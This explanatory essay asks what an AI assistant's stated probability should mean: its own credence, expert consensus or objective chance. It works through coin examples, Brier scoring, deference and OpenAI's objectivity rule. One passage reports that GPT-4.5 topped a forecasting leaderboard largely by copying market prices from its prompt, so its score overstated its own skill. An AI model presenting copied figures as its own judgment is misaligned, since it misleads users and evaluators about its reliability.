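# What an AI assistant's stated probability should mean: its own credence, expert consensus or objective chance

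## Three things a stated probability can report

A user asks an AI assistant how likely it is to rain on Saturday, and the assistant replies "70%". The number could be how strongly the assistant itself expects rain, what weather forecasters think, or an estimate of the atmosphere's tendency to produce rain, which would exist even if nobody had an opinion about it.

These readings can give different numbers for the same Saturday, and different facts are relevant to each. If the 70% stands for the forecasters' view, the user can check it today by looking up their forecasts. If it stands for the assistant's own expectation, a forecasters' figure of 40% disagrees with it but doesn't refute it, and the user might want to know why they differ. If it is about the atmosphere, neither opinion settles whether it is right, and Saturday's weather won't either, since rain sometimes falls when the chance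 of it was low. Few authors have asked which of these an assistant ought to mean. The terms for asking come from philosophy, weather forecasting and research on language models, the text-trained systems that assistants run on.

### Credence, consensus and chance

The standard axioms of probability, which Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1933, specify how probabilities combine but not what they measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes three main concepts: how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim, how confident an agent is in the claim, and a physical feature of a system, such as a radium atom's probability of decaying this year, which doesn't depend on what anyone thinks.

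A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, from 0 to 1, given everything the believer has taken into account. Philosophers have long tied credence to betting. On an analysis that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Bruno de Finetti, an agent has credence 0.7 in rain if it would be equally willing to buy or sell, for 70 cents, a bet that pays a dollar if it rains. This analysis has known problems, such as that people bluff and that a dollar matters more to a poor person. There are also rival accounts, and Lennertz (2025) notes one on which credences are mental states that reduce to more basic ones. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, consider it plausible but unsettled that language models have credences at all.

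A credence reflects "everything the believer has taken into account". *What's this probability you're reporting?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts with a speaker who announces 90% and, when challenged, explains that the figure is a credence according to the speaker's own model or models. A model's output differs from a credence because a credence also includes doubt about the model. For example, an engineer's calculation may contain no probabilities and simply show the bridge standing. When the engineer then calls collapse "unlikely", the doubt comes from the possibility that the calculation missed something.

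Expert consensus is a summary of what the relevant experts think, such as their average probability or the share who accept the claim. It is not on the encyclopedia's list because it is calculated from other people's credences by a rule somebody has to choose. Different rules can give very different numbers. If ten forecasters each put rain at 60%, their average is 60%, but the share who think rain more likely than not is 100%.

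Forecasting contests routinely compute such summaries. In April 2026, the top entry on ForecastBench, a public leaderboard for human and AI forecasts, was the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reproduces the ranking. The two AI entries just below had both used a crowd's forecast, so their probabilities already included some consensus. This can be hard to detect from the probability alone. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four AI systems forecast all 104 matches of the tournament and agreed on the most likely result in 92% of them. But the share of each system's forecasts that cited the betting market, itself a kind of pooled opinion, ranged from 12% to 100%. Citing the market doesn't prove that its odds influenced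 the forecast, but two forecasts of 60% from that contest could have been reached in quite different ways.

Objective chance is a probability that exists in the world regardless of what anyone believes, such as a coin's tendency to land heads. Philosophers disagree about what it is. Frequentists identify it with how often a result occurs in a class of cases. On this view, a coin tossed only once has a chance of heads of either 0 or 1, and a person's chance of reaching 80 depends on whether we count them among non-smokers or among philosophy professors. Propensity theorists identify chance with a physical disposition of the setup, but critics reply that this names chance without explaining it. The disagreement hardly matters for a coin, but it does matter for an election, which happens only once.

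### Two coins in a bag

A bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin that look alike. One kind lands heads 80% of the time and the other 20%. Someone draws a coin. How likely is it to land heads on the next toss?

The objective chance is 80% or 20%, depending on the coin, and no toss changes it.

An assistant that has seen no toss gives each kind of coin a probability of one half, and works out:

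0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50

So the assistant's credence in heads is 50%, the average of the coin's possible chances of heads, weighted by how probable each one is. The assistant can be certain that the coin's chance of heads is not 50% and still be right to answer "50%".

Now some experts watch one toss, and it lands heads. Heads is better evidence for the 80% kind than for the other. The standard rule for learning from evidence, conditioning, tells them to take the probability that the coin was of the 80% kind and landed heads, and divide it by the total probability of heads:

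(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80

They are now 80% sure that they have the 80% coin, which leaves 20% for the other. For the next toss:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68

Each expert says 68%, so their average is 68% too.

The assistant then learns of that toss and sees a second one, which also lands heads. It starts from the 0.80 and 0.20 that the first toss justified and conditions again:

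(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.64 / 0.68 ≈ 0.941

0.941 × 0.8 + 0.059 × 0.2 ≈ 0.753 + 0.012 = 0.765

The assistant's credence in heads on the next toss is 76.5%. The expert consensus is still 68%, because the experts haven't seen the second toss. The objective chance is still either 80% or 20%.

Suppose the coin is of the 20% kind, which gives two heads in a row one time in 25. The experts' 68% and the assistant's 76.5% are then both further from the coin's chance of heads than the assistant's initial 50%, though nobody has reasoned badly. If the assistant now tells a user "there is a 76.5% chance of heads", the statement is accurate as a report of its own credence, but 8.5 percentage points too high as a report of what the experts think and 56.5 points too high as a claim about the coin.

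### The event and the answer

A percentage can also express either event probability, which is how likely something is to happen or be true, or answer confidence, which is how likely the answer just given is to be correct.

The assistant's probability for an event and its confidence in its answer are easy to confuse because they often coincide. After two heads, the assistant predicts "heads", and 76.5% is both its probability for heads and its confidence in that prediction. After two tails, its probability for heads would be 23.5%, but it would predict "tails" with 76.5% confidence. The two numbers also differ if the user asks for the coin's chance of heads instead of a prediction. After two heads, the best answer is "80%", and the assistant should be 94.1% confident in it, because that is the probability that the coin is the kind that lands heads 80% of the time.

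Researchers ask language models both for the probability of an event and for the probability that the model's own answer is correct. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) has models state the probability that a question on a prediction market, where people trade on future events, resolves to Yes. One variant also collects the probability of No and averages the Yes probability with 1 minus the No probability, so a model that gives 70% for Yes and an inconsistent 40% for No ends up with (0.7 + 0.6) / 2, or 65%. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a model sees a multiple-choice question and its own earlier answer, then picks one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", for how likely that answer is to be right. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) writes the same idea as a formula, in which the stated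 confidence should approximate Pr(y = 1 | x, c), where x is the question, c is the model's answer, and y equals 1 if the answer is factually correct.

In one prompt, *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) has the model give both the probability that a question will resolve as true and its confidence in that probability, from 0 to 1. The second number is hard to interpret. A single event either happens or doesn't, and neither outcome shows whether "70%" was right, so it is unclear what confidence in that figure should be checked against. In the bag example, the second number has a clear meaning because there are only two possible values for the coin's chance.

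A stated probability can also report an answer's frequency in text, which has little to do with belief about events. A technique called Verbalized Sampling has a model produce several answers, each with a probability attached. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) points out that the technique's developers tested those probabilities, on questions such as naming a state, by comparing them with how often each answer occurs in a body of text. In that case, a "15%" beside "California" would describe how often the word turns up.

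Most of these numbers are verbalized confidence, which is a probability or hedge that a model writes in its output. *SteerConf* (2025) gives the example "I am 80% confident in answer A". Researchers can also compute confidence from the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, or from repeated answers. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence* draws three more answers to the same question and counts how many match the original. A model might write "90%" when only two of the three match, which is an agreement score of 67%.

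### Checking the numbers

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the claims prove true. If a forecaster gives 70% to twenty claims and fourteen prove true, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level; if only ten do, the forecaster is overconfident. In an early comparison of this sort, *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau sorted 85 rain forecasts into bands by probability. Even in the band from 80% to 100%, it rained no more than half of the time.

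Calibration cannot show which meaning a number has, because every number in the coin example is perfectly calibrated, whether it is a credence or an objective chance. If someone draws a coin from the bag a thousand times and tosses it three times after each draw, on average 500 of the draws start with heads, as the 50% credence implies. Of those 500, 340 have a second head (68%), and of those 340, 260 have a third (76.5%). Anyone who could tell the coins apart would find heads on 80% of tosses with one kind and 20% with the other.

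They differ in how much the speaker knows, and the Brier score reflects that difference. The score is the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over cases. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. If it rains on seven of ten days with that forecast, the average score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whether or not it rains.

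Brier's own version adds the squared gap for "rain" to the squared gap for "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the figure people usually quote now. For ten actual forecasts, with rain on three of the occasions, he calculated a score of 0.19. Saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42, and saying 20% every time would have scored 0.44. The constant 30% forecast is perfectly calibrated on those ten occasions, but its score is more than twice as bad as the real forecaster's because the real forecaster could partly distinguish the rainy occasions from the dry ones.

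The coins show the same pattern. The scores here are long-run averages over many draws, on the present-day scale from 0 to 1:

| What the speaker knows | Stated probability of heads | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No tosses | 50% | 0.250 |
| One toss | 68% after heads, 32% after tails | 0.218 |
| Two tosses | 76.5% after two heads, 50% after one of each, 23.5% after two tails | 0.202 |
| Which kind of coin it is | 80% or 20% | 0.160 |

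Brier also wanted to keep forecasters from playing the system by putting down whatever the scoring method favored instead of what they thought. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster expects the best score by stating its actual credence. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, write this condition as S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q), which means that for a forecaster who believes Q, the expected penalty for announcing Q is no greater than for announcing any other P. If only Q achieves the minimum, the rule is strictly proper.

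The Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, is strictly proper, which means that forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score only by announcing their actual credence. If a forecaster's credence in rain is 0.7, announcing 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Announcing 90% gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, and announcing 100% gives 0.30. In general, the expected score is 0.21 plus the squared distance between the announced probability and 0.7. The unsquared gap would not be a strictly proper score. Announcing 70% would then give an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, and announcing 100% would give only 0.30, so the forecaster would do best to exaggerate.

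Proper scoring rules encourage a forecaster "to be honest" about its own credence, as Gneiting and Raftery (2005) put it in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. An assistant that believes 76.5% but repeats the experts' 68% expects its Brier score to be worse by the square of the difference, about 0.007. That penalty is small, but it gives the assistant a reason to state its own credence instead of the consensus.

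### Missing knowledge and randomness

Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge about something that could be known, while aleatory uncertainty is the uncertainty we attribute to randomness in the process itself.

Uncertainty about which coin came out of the bag is epistemic, and uncertainty about how a coin of a known kind will land is aleatory. In the table, someone who knows the kind of coin still averages 0.16, so that part of the score is aleatory. Someone who has seen no toss averages 0.25, and the extra 0.09 comes from not knowing the kind of coin. Seeing two tosses reduces the extra to about 0.04. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses an ordinary fair coin as the standard case in which no further data will improve on 50%. An assistant may therefore say "50%" about both the fair coin and the coin from the bag, but after seeing a single toss land heads, it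 should still say 50% for the fair coin and 68% for the coin from the bag.

The line between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty depends on what we count as knowable. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the full physical state of a tossed coin could predict how it would land better than chance, which would make the uncertainty epistemic rather than aleatory.

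More of the same data doesn't always reduce uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge. This is a problem for a definition machine-learning researchers often use, in which epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example in which a fair coin flip fixes a hidden fact that affects the results in one place but not in another. All the training data come from the place where the fact has no effect, so no amount of such data reveals it, but one observation from the other place reveals it completely.

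Measures of epistemic uncertainty also conflict. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, imagine a learner left with two hypotheses, that a result always occurs and that it never does. The learner has as much epistemic uncertainty as possible if the term means disagreement between the remaining hypotheses, but almost none if it means how many hypotheses remain.

English seems to mark the difference. A confidence statement, such as "I am 70% sure", is about the speaker, while a likelihood statement, such as "there is a 70% chance", is about the world, and readers may take the two differently. But speakers don't keep to this distinction. Before any toss, it is ordinary to say "there is a 50% chance of heads" about the coin from the bag, even though no coin in the bag has a 50% chance of landing heads.

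## The case for reporting the model's own credence

An AI assistant that reports its own credence can still take account of expert opinion and the physics of a coin toss, because both are evidence and a credence should reflect all the evidence the assistant has. This is the main reason to prefer credences, though the argument was developed mostly with human speakers in mind. Applying it to an assistant also assumes that language models have credences, or something close enough.

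### What a credence takes in

If the assistant learns that the coin from the bag has an 80% chance of landing heads, and knows nothing else that bears on the next toss, its credence in heads should be 80%. Philosophers call the rule that credence should follow known chances the Principal Principle. If the assistant doesn't know which kind of coin it is, the user can still act on the assistant's credence.

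Expert opinion can enter a credence in a similar way. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, describes someone who defers completely to a weather forecaster and so adopts her probability, whatever it is:

P(H | adviser has P′) = P′(H)

P is the listener's probability, P′ is the adviser's, and H is a claim such as "it will rain". The rule fails if the listener knows something relevant that the adviser doesn't. In Elga's example, the listener has been secretly seeding the clouds, and the forecaster, unaware of this, puts rain at 5%. The listener should adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding:

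P(H | adviser has P′) = P′(H | X)

X is the listener's extra information. In the coin example, X is the second head, which the experts didn't see. Their probability for heads, conditional on that toss, is 76.5%, the same as the assistant's credence. So the assistant can defer completely to the experts' judgment and still have a credence that differs from the consensus. If it could report only the consensus, it would have to ignore the second toss.

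Credences also have settled rules for their use. Conditioning governs how they change with evidence, and betting shows what goes wrong when they are inconsistent. If a model gives 70% to Yes and 40% to No, its credences imply that 70 cents is a fair price for a bet that pays a dollar if the answer is Yes, and 40 cents for one that pays a dollar if it is No. Buying both bets costs $1.10 and returns $1, a loss of 10 cents whichever answer is correct.

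A model can have a credence even when nobody has polled the experts and no chance is known, as when a user asks whether a landlord will return a deposit. It may be able to have one even when no future observation will settle the question. One commenter on *What's this probability you're reporting?* says that people can assign a probability to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics without ever expecting to see it confirmed. Another replies that doing so has little point if the answer makes no difference to anything anyone will observe.

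But in practice, models don't take into account everything a credence could. On ForecastBench, the leaderboard for human and AI forecasts, entrants can see a market price for many of the questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested 527 entries and found that 442 scored significantly worse than the market, while none demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. The comparison is a little harsh because it uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, ten days later than the price in the prompt.

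ForecastBench's own baseline models provide a cleaner test because the organizers run them both with and without the market price. On an index where higher is better and a constant 50% forecast earns 50, Dominus reports a median of 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the displayed price unchanged would have earned about 70.9, so the models lowered their scores by departing from it. A rational credence shouldn't do worse, on average, than one of its inputs, and users of those models would have been better off with the market price.

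### Answering for the number

When an assistant reports 68% as its own credence, it is responsible for any error in that figure, whereas the experts would be responsible if it were only passing on their estimate. Enough errors in its own credences will worsen its Brier score, which developers can use to correct the assistant and users can use to decide how much to trust it.

A copied number is much weaker evidence about the assistant. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 led all models on ForecastBench's market questions in 2025 largely by repeating the prices in its prompt. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Copying worked well because the markets were accurate, but the score provided little evidence about GPT-4.5's own forecasting ability.

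An agent with less information than the market should have a credence close to the market price, so a model that copies the price may still be reporting its own credence. But the forecasts alone don't show whether the model weighed the price against other evidence or just repeated it.

### Probabilities from a model of the situation

People often give a probability that is explicitly not their overall credence, such as their "inside view" or the probability "on my model", where a model is a description of how some part of the world works. *What's this probability you're reporting?* argues that such numbers are ambiguous in a way that credences are not.

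A deterministic model predicts a single outcome, so a percentage attached to that prediction can only express doubt about the model, as in the example of the engineer's bridge. A stochastic model, such as an economic model with random shocks, produces probabilities, but these describe randomness in the system, or in a simplified picture of it, not how sure the speaker is.

The speaker might instead be averaging an ensemble of models. If nine of ten models predict an event, equal weights give 90%, but the speaker needs a reason for choosing those ten models and weighting them equally. A speaker who chooses the models and weights by overall judgment is very close to stating a credence. If the speaker chose them in some other way, the listener needs to know how, because most of the information is in that choice.

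According to the post, "90% on my model" doesn't identify a procedure, whereas there are established theories of how to bet on credences, combine them and respond when other people's differ. The post doesn't conclude that such numbers are useless, since people with limited time may decide well by checking a few scenarios or looking for a plan that holds up across many models.

One commenter offers a way to rescue the inside view by reading it as a conditional probability, P(E | the model is correct), where E is the event. This makes the number well defined, but it leaves the listener with work to do. Suppose the speaker gives E a 90% probability if the model is correct, is 70% sure that it is, and would otherwise put E at 50%. The speaker's overall credence is:

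0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.63 + 0.15 = 0.78

Someone who hears only "90%" can't calculate the 78%. The commenter also points out that a deterministic model can leave the speaker with a conditional probability between 0% and 100%, because the speaker may be unsure of the facts that go into it. Someone replying in the thread accepts this and gives the example of a model that predicts E only if some quantity is above a threshold. If the speaker gives a 50% probability to the quantity being above the threshold, E also gets 50%. But that result is built from an ordinary credence about the quantity, so the person replying hesitates to call it an inside view.

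### Before and after hearing other people

A speaker who always reports credences can report either an all-things-considered credence, which takes account of what other people believe, or an independent impression, which doesn't. *Independent impressions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that an impression can take account of other people's reasons, but not the mere fact that they hold their view.

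*Naming beliefs* (Finney, 2008) discusses a complaint by the blog commenter Rolf Nelson that there was no good term for a belief held before deferring to others. Eliezer Yudkowsky then suggested "independent impression", according to the EA Forum's *Independent impression*. The economist Robin Hanson later doubted that such impressions could be sharply separated from beliefs that defer to others. A belief taken from an encyclopedia, for example, might count as either. The problem is worse for a language model, which learned nearly everything from text that other people wrote. Its independent impression can at most mean the probability it would give before seeing what particular people now think about the question.

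How far the two credences differ depends on how much deference is reasonable. *Philosophical Majoritarianism*, an early post on the blog Overcoming Bias, treats the average opinion of humanity as generally a better guide than one's own judgment. Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, argues that people should give their own view no more weight than that of any other equally reliable person. Suppose Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice, who is just as good a judge and has the same evidence, is 40% sure. An outsider who knows nothing about trees should say 60%. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should say 60% too, since neither has a reason to think the other is the one who is wrong.

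Elga defends the equal weight view with an example in which two equally good judges disagree about which horse won a race. If one of them could stay 70% confident of being right, the disagreement alone would be evidence that this judge was the better of the two, which is absurd. Defenders of a rival view answer that whoever actually read the evidence correctly may stand by that reading. Lewis also concedes that few of the relevant experts accept strong modesty, so a modest person should perhaps give it up.

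If strong modesty is correct, a good assistant's credence will stay close to expert consensus and depart from it mainly when the assistant has information the experts lack. Reporting its own credence then matters most on questions with new evidence or no experts.

Someone who is modest about what to believe must still choose which number to report. Lewis thinks the impression is usually more useful to make public, because it helps others combine opinions. *Independent impressions* recommends being ready to give either and saying which it is, but basing decisions on the all-things-considered belief. So a user deciding whether to take an umbrella needs the assistant's all-things-considered credence, while a user collecting opinions from several sources may need its impression to avoid problems when combining them.

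### Counting one toss twice

In another version of the bag-of-coins example, the assistant has seen no toss. The experts have seen one, which landed heads, and they say 68%. The assistant trusts them and has nothing to add, so its all-things-considered credence is also 68%. It accurately reports this number to a user who has already heard from the experts.

The user knows that someone who has seen no toss starts at 50%, and that a single head raises this to 68%. Having heard 68% twice, the user concludes that there were two tosses and that both landed heads. Heads is four times as likely from the 80% kind of coin as from the 20% kind, so the user multiplies:

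4 × 4 = 16, or odds of 16 to 1 for the 80% kind

These are the odds after two heads, so the user gives heads a 76.5% chance on the next toss, when the evidence supports only 68%. If a second assistant repeats the number and the user counts it as further evidence, the odds become 64 to 1 and the user's probability rises to about 79%, still based on one toss.

If the assistant had reported its independent impression of 50%, the user would have correctly stayed at 68%. But if the assistant had seen a separate toss land heads, without hearing from the experts, it would again have said 68%, and the user should then have concluded 76.5%. The user hears the same two numbers in both cases, so they can't tell from them whether to stay at 68% or move to 76.5%.

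Averaging wouldn't solve this, because independent evidence can justify a probability more extreme than either speaker's. In *Share likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs*, Jane and James are each 20% sure at first that a coin is biased toward heads. After five tosses each, Jane says 65% and James 39%, but their combined evidence supports 83%. The post suggests that people share the strength of their evidence instead: Jane's tosses are about 7.5 times as likely if the coin is biased, and James's about 2.5 times. It warns against multiplying these figures unless the evidence is independent. An assistant that had seen no toss would report a factor of 1, so nobody would count the experts' toss twice.

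People can also change their minds too little when the opinion they hear already includes their own. In an example from *EA Concepts*, Aaron thinks there is a 60% chance of rain and tells Max, an equally good forecaster whose own impression is 80%. Max averages the two and says 70%. Aaron then averages Max's 70% with his own 60% and reaches 65%, although he would have reached 70% if Max had said 80%. A user who gives an assistant an opinion before asking for a probability could likewise get an answer that partly repeats that opinion.

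### One assistant and many users

If millions of people ask the same assistant and adopt its credence, they all share its mistakes. Skipper's *Wise Groups and Humble Persons* describes a quiz in which this kind of deference can make a group less accurate. Each team has a captain who is right 80% of the time and 98 members who are each right 60% of the time, and the team gives the majority's answer. If the members defer to the captain, the team is right 80% of the time. If they vote on their own judgment instead, it is right about 98% of the time, because independent errors tend to cancel out.

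Deferring to an adviser works better than independent judgment when the adviser is accurate enough. If a captain is right 90% of the time and the members are right 55% of the time, a team that defers to the captain is right 90% of the time, and a team whose members stick to their own judgments is right about 86% of the time. When users decide only for themselves, each does better following an adviser who is right 80% of the time than relying on their own judgment, which is right 60% of the time. The loss comes when users pool their judgments, as in a vote or a market, or when many people making the same mistake on the same day is worse than the same number of scattered mistakes.

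Under Skipper's remedy, team members can believe the captain and still vote for the answer they favored at first. To apply this to an AI assistant, users would have to form a view before they consult it. Having a variety of advisers can also help. In another of Skipper's examples, 100 voters who are each right 55% of the time are right 82% of the time as a group. If each pair of voters has its own adviser who is right 90% of the time, the group is right 99.9% of the time. Different AI models would bring that benefit only if their errors were fairly independent. The four systems that forecast the 2026 World Cup nearly always agreed on the most likely result, though some of that agreement may only reflect obvious favorites.

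This is a real drawback, but an assistant that gave everyone the expert consensus would also make its users' opinions more alike. The consensus does have one advantage, because averaging many experts' views cancels some of their individual errors before users see the number. A credence has that advantage only if the assistant gives the experts enough weight, and the ForecastBench results are a reason to doubt that models always do.

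### Grounds the user cannot see

Users can look up a survey of experts, but they can't inspect a language model to find out why it gave a probability of 70%. Elga notes that deferring to a forecaster means trusting both her information and her judgment, and that doing so would be a mistake if she were visibly drunk. Users have no comparable way to notice that a model is reasoning badly.

People defer to doctors whose reasoning they can't check, and a track record can partly make up for being unable to check. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The human forecasts date from 2024, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing steadily improving systems with them. Good Judgment sells human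 forecasts, but the institute also acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. The systems could also search for information and combine several models, so their record doesn't necessarily apply to a percentage that an assistant gives in passing.

Katja Grace, in *Impression track records*, suggests that track records may be more useful for impressions than for beliefs, because a track record is meant to show how much weight a source deserves. A record of all-things-considered credences reflects both a speaker's own insight and their skill at choosing whom to follow. That combination is what matters to a user who simply acts on the assistant's number, but a user who also consults the experts can't tell from even an excellent record whether a particular estimate adds anything to what the experts have already said.

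## The case for reporting expert consensus

If an assistant only reports the probability that experts have given, users know the number adds nothing to the experts' view, and they can check it against what the experts said without waiting to find out whether the claim is true.

Few authors have argued that expert consensus should be the standard meaning of an assistant's probabilities. The case draws on one developer's rules for its models and on research comparing human and AI forecasters.

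### Numbers with an outside source

Suppose the assistant tells a user that the experts' median in a published survey is 70%, when it is 60%. Anyone who opens the survey can find the mistake. If the assistant had offered 70% as its own credence, a critic would have to collect many such numbers and compare them with the outcomes. That takes decades for questions about 2050 and is impossible for questions that no outcome will settle.

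Reporting expert consensus also makes it harder for a developer to bias the answers. A company could train its model to have a low credence that the company's products are dangerous, and nobody could point to the correct credence. If the model reports a survey of experts instead, a false report is easier to catch because people can compare it with the survey.

Reporting expert consensus also limits one model's influence over public opinion. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, covers assistants with hundreds of millions of users, and the company wants its assistant "to assist humanity, not to shape it". If such an assistant gives everyone its own credence, one model's judgment has more influence than any single expert's. Opinions still converge if it reports the experts' median, but on a figure that many people produced and that others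 can dispute in public.

Reporting the consensus isn't neutral either, because it strengthens whatever view is already dominant. OpenAI similarly writes that refusing to discuss a polarizing topic "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative".

Reporting consensus also suits people who can't judge a model's reasoning. A patient who asks how likely a treatment is to work can rarely tell whether the model reached its answer of 70% carefully. But the patient may have good reasons to trust specialists as a group, such as their training and their habit of correcting each other in print. Those reasons apply to an accurate report of what specialists think, but not to the model's own opinion. How much this matters depends on how good the model's opinion is.

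### OpenAI's objectivity rule

OpenAI holds part of this view. Under the rule "Assume an objective point of view" in its October 2025 Model Spec, the assistant should answer factual questions with evidence from reliable sources, "emphasizing positions with the strongest scientific support". On topics with several perspectives, it should give each one attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support".

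Experts usually accept the claims that the evidence supports, but not always. A survey can measure what experts accept, but assessing the evidence takes judgment, and the assistant has to supply that judgment itself if most experts haven't yet taken a new result into account. So the rule leaves open whether the assistant should report the consensus or its own reading of the evidence.

In OpenAI's examples of good answers, the assistant sometimes attributes a claim to experts instead of asserting it. When a user assumes the Earth is flat, the assistant replies that "the consensus among scientists is that the Earth is roughly a sphere". If the user is curious, it gives evidence, such as a departing ship's hull disappearing before its masts. If the user just insists, it answers that scientific consensus is otherwise and that it isn't there to persuade anyone. Citing the consensus lets the assistant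 disagree without pressing its own opinion.

AI consciousness is a harder case. When a user asks the assistant whether it is conscious, it should say neither yes nor no. OpenAI calls this a practical choice and says "we believe it reflects the current scientific consensus". It adds that the answer is safer for users who are learning about AI and that researchers can easily remove it.

The consensus in this case is that the question is open. That isn't a probability, not even 50%, because experts can agree that a question is unsettled while giving very different odds. OpenAI's sample answer also includes the words "I'm quite uncertain", so the assistant presents the state of the debate as its own state of mind, which can mislead users.

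The same document's guidance on uncertainty also falls short of a full case for consensus. Under that guidance, the assistant should avoid percentages unless a user or developer asks for them. OpenAI instead suggests phrases such as "I think" and "I believe", which sound like reports of a credence, and "If my sources are correct", which makes the answer depend on other people's work. The guidance doesn't specify which of these a requested percentage should stand for.

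Users and developers can override the objectivity rule, but only explicitly. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls truthfulness and objectivity "anchors for trust and predictability" that shouldn't change with the tone of a conversation. OpenAI also commits never to use its own behind-the-scenes instructions to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT. Outside developers have more freedom. In one example from the Model Spec, a developer instructs the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. People who use another company's app therefore can't assume that its answers follow the objectivity rule.

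OpenAI has revised the October 2025 text at least three times. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 version added guidance on teenagers, false premises and the assistant's capabilities and limits, along with "a few other small changes". The notes list no change to the objectivity rule or the consciousness example. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values, which it introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them "philosophically and practically similar".

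### Seven experts at 90% and three at 20%

Ten experts assess a claim. Seven of them put it at 90% and three put it at 20%. The mean is:

(7 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.2) / 10 = 6.9 / 10 = 0.69

The median, which is the midpoint when the ten forecasts are in order, is 90%. The share of experts who think the claim more likely than not is 70%, which is close to the mean only by coincidence. If the seven experts who said 90% had said 51% instead, that share would still be 70%, but the mean would be 42%.

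Another reasonable rule is the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging. A third is to average the forecasts' log odds, where a change from 98% to 99% counts for much more than a change from 50% to 51%.

| Rule | "Consensus" of the ten experts |
|---|---|
| Mean | 69% |
| Share who think the claim more likely than not | 70% |
| Trimmed mean | 72.5% |
| Average of log odds | 75% |
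| Median | 90% |

An assistant could truthfully give any of these numbers as the experts' view. But none of the ten experts believes a number close to 69%, so a user who hears only the mean won't learn that there are two camps. The numbers also shift by different amounts when experts change their minds. If three of the seven move from 90% to 20%, the mean falls from 69% to 48%, while the median falls from 90% to 20%.

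We can test which rule for combining forecasts predicts best. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 498 ForecastBench questions to which both superforecasters and members of the public had given probabilities. The superforecasters' median and mean had nearly equal Brier scores, 0.1110 and 0.1123. For the public, the median did better, scoring 0.1450 against 0.1586 for the mean, probably because the public makes more wild guesses, and a few of these move a mean much more than a median.

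### Why an average can be too timid

Three experts start at 50% on some claim. Each then finds a different, independent piece of evidence and moves to 70%. The mean and median of their probabilities are now both 70%.

But someone who had all three pieces of evidence would be much more confident. A move from 50% to 70% takes the odds from 1 to 1 up to 7 to 3, so each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3. Together they give:

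(7/3)³ ≈ 12.7, or odds of 12.7 to 1

12.7 / 13.7 ≈ 0.93

The pooled evidence supports a probability of about 93%. If the three experts had instead read the same study, 70% would be right. As with the coin tosses, you can't tell from the forecasts alone which case it is.

Forecasting researchers often handle this by extremizing, which means pushing an average away from 50%. Alur and colleagues give a standard formula for n forecasts p₁ to pₙ:

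log(p / (1 − p)) = (d / n) × the sum of log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

With d = 1, this is the plain average of log odds, and the three experts' combined forecast is 70%. With d = 3, which assumes their evidence is fully independent, the forecast is 93%. Alur and colleagues set d to the square root of 3 (about 1.73), a value from earlier theoretical work, which gives 81%.

Alur and colleagues applied a close variant of this formula to an AI system's averaged forecasts, and the Brier score on the 498 questions improved from 0.1140 to 0.1076. That gain may have little to do with independent evidence. The forecasts came from repeated runs of one system, and the researchers found that language models hedge toward 50%, for instance by saying 60% when 85% would be right. They suspect that training on human ratings causes this.

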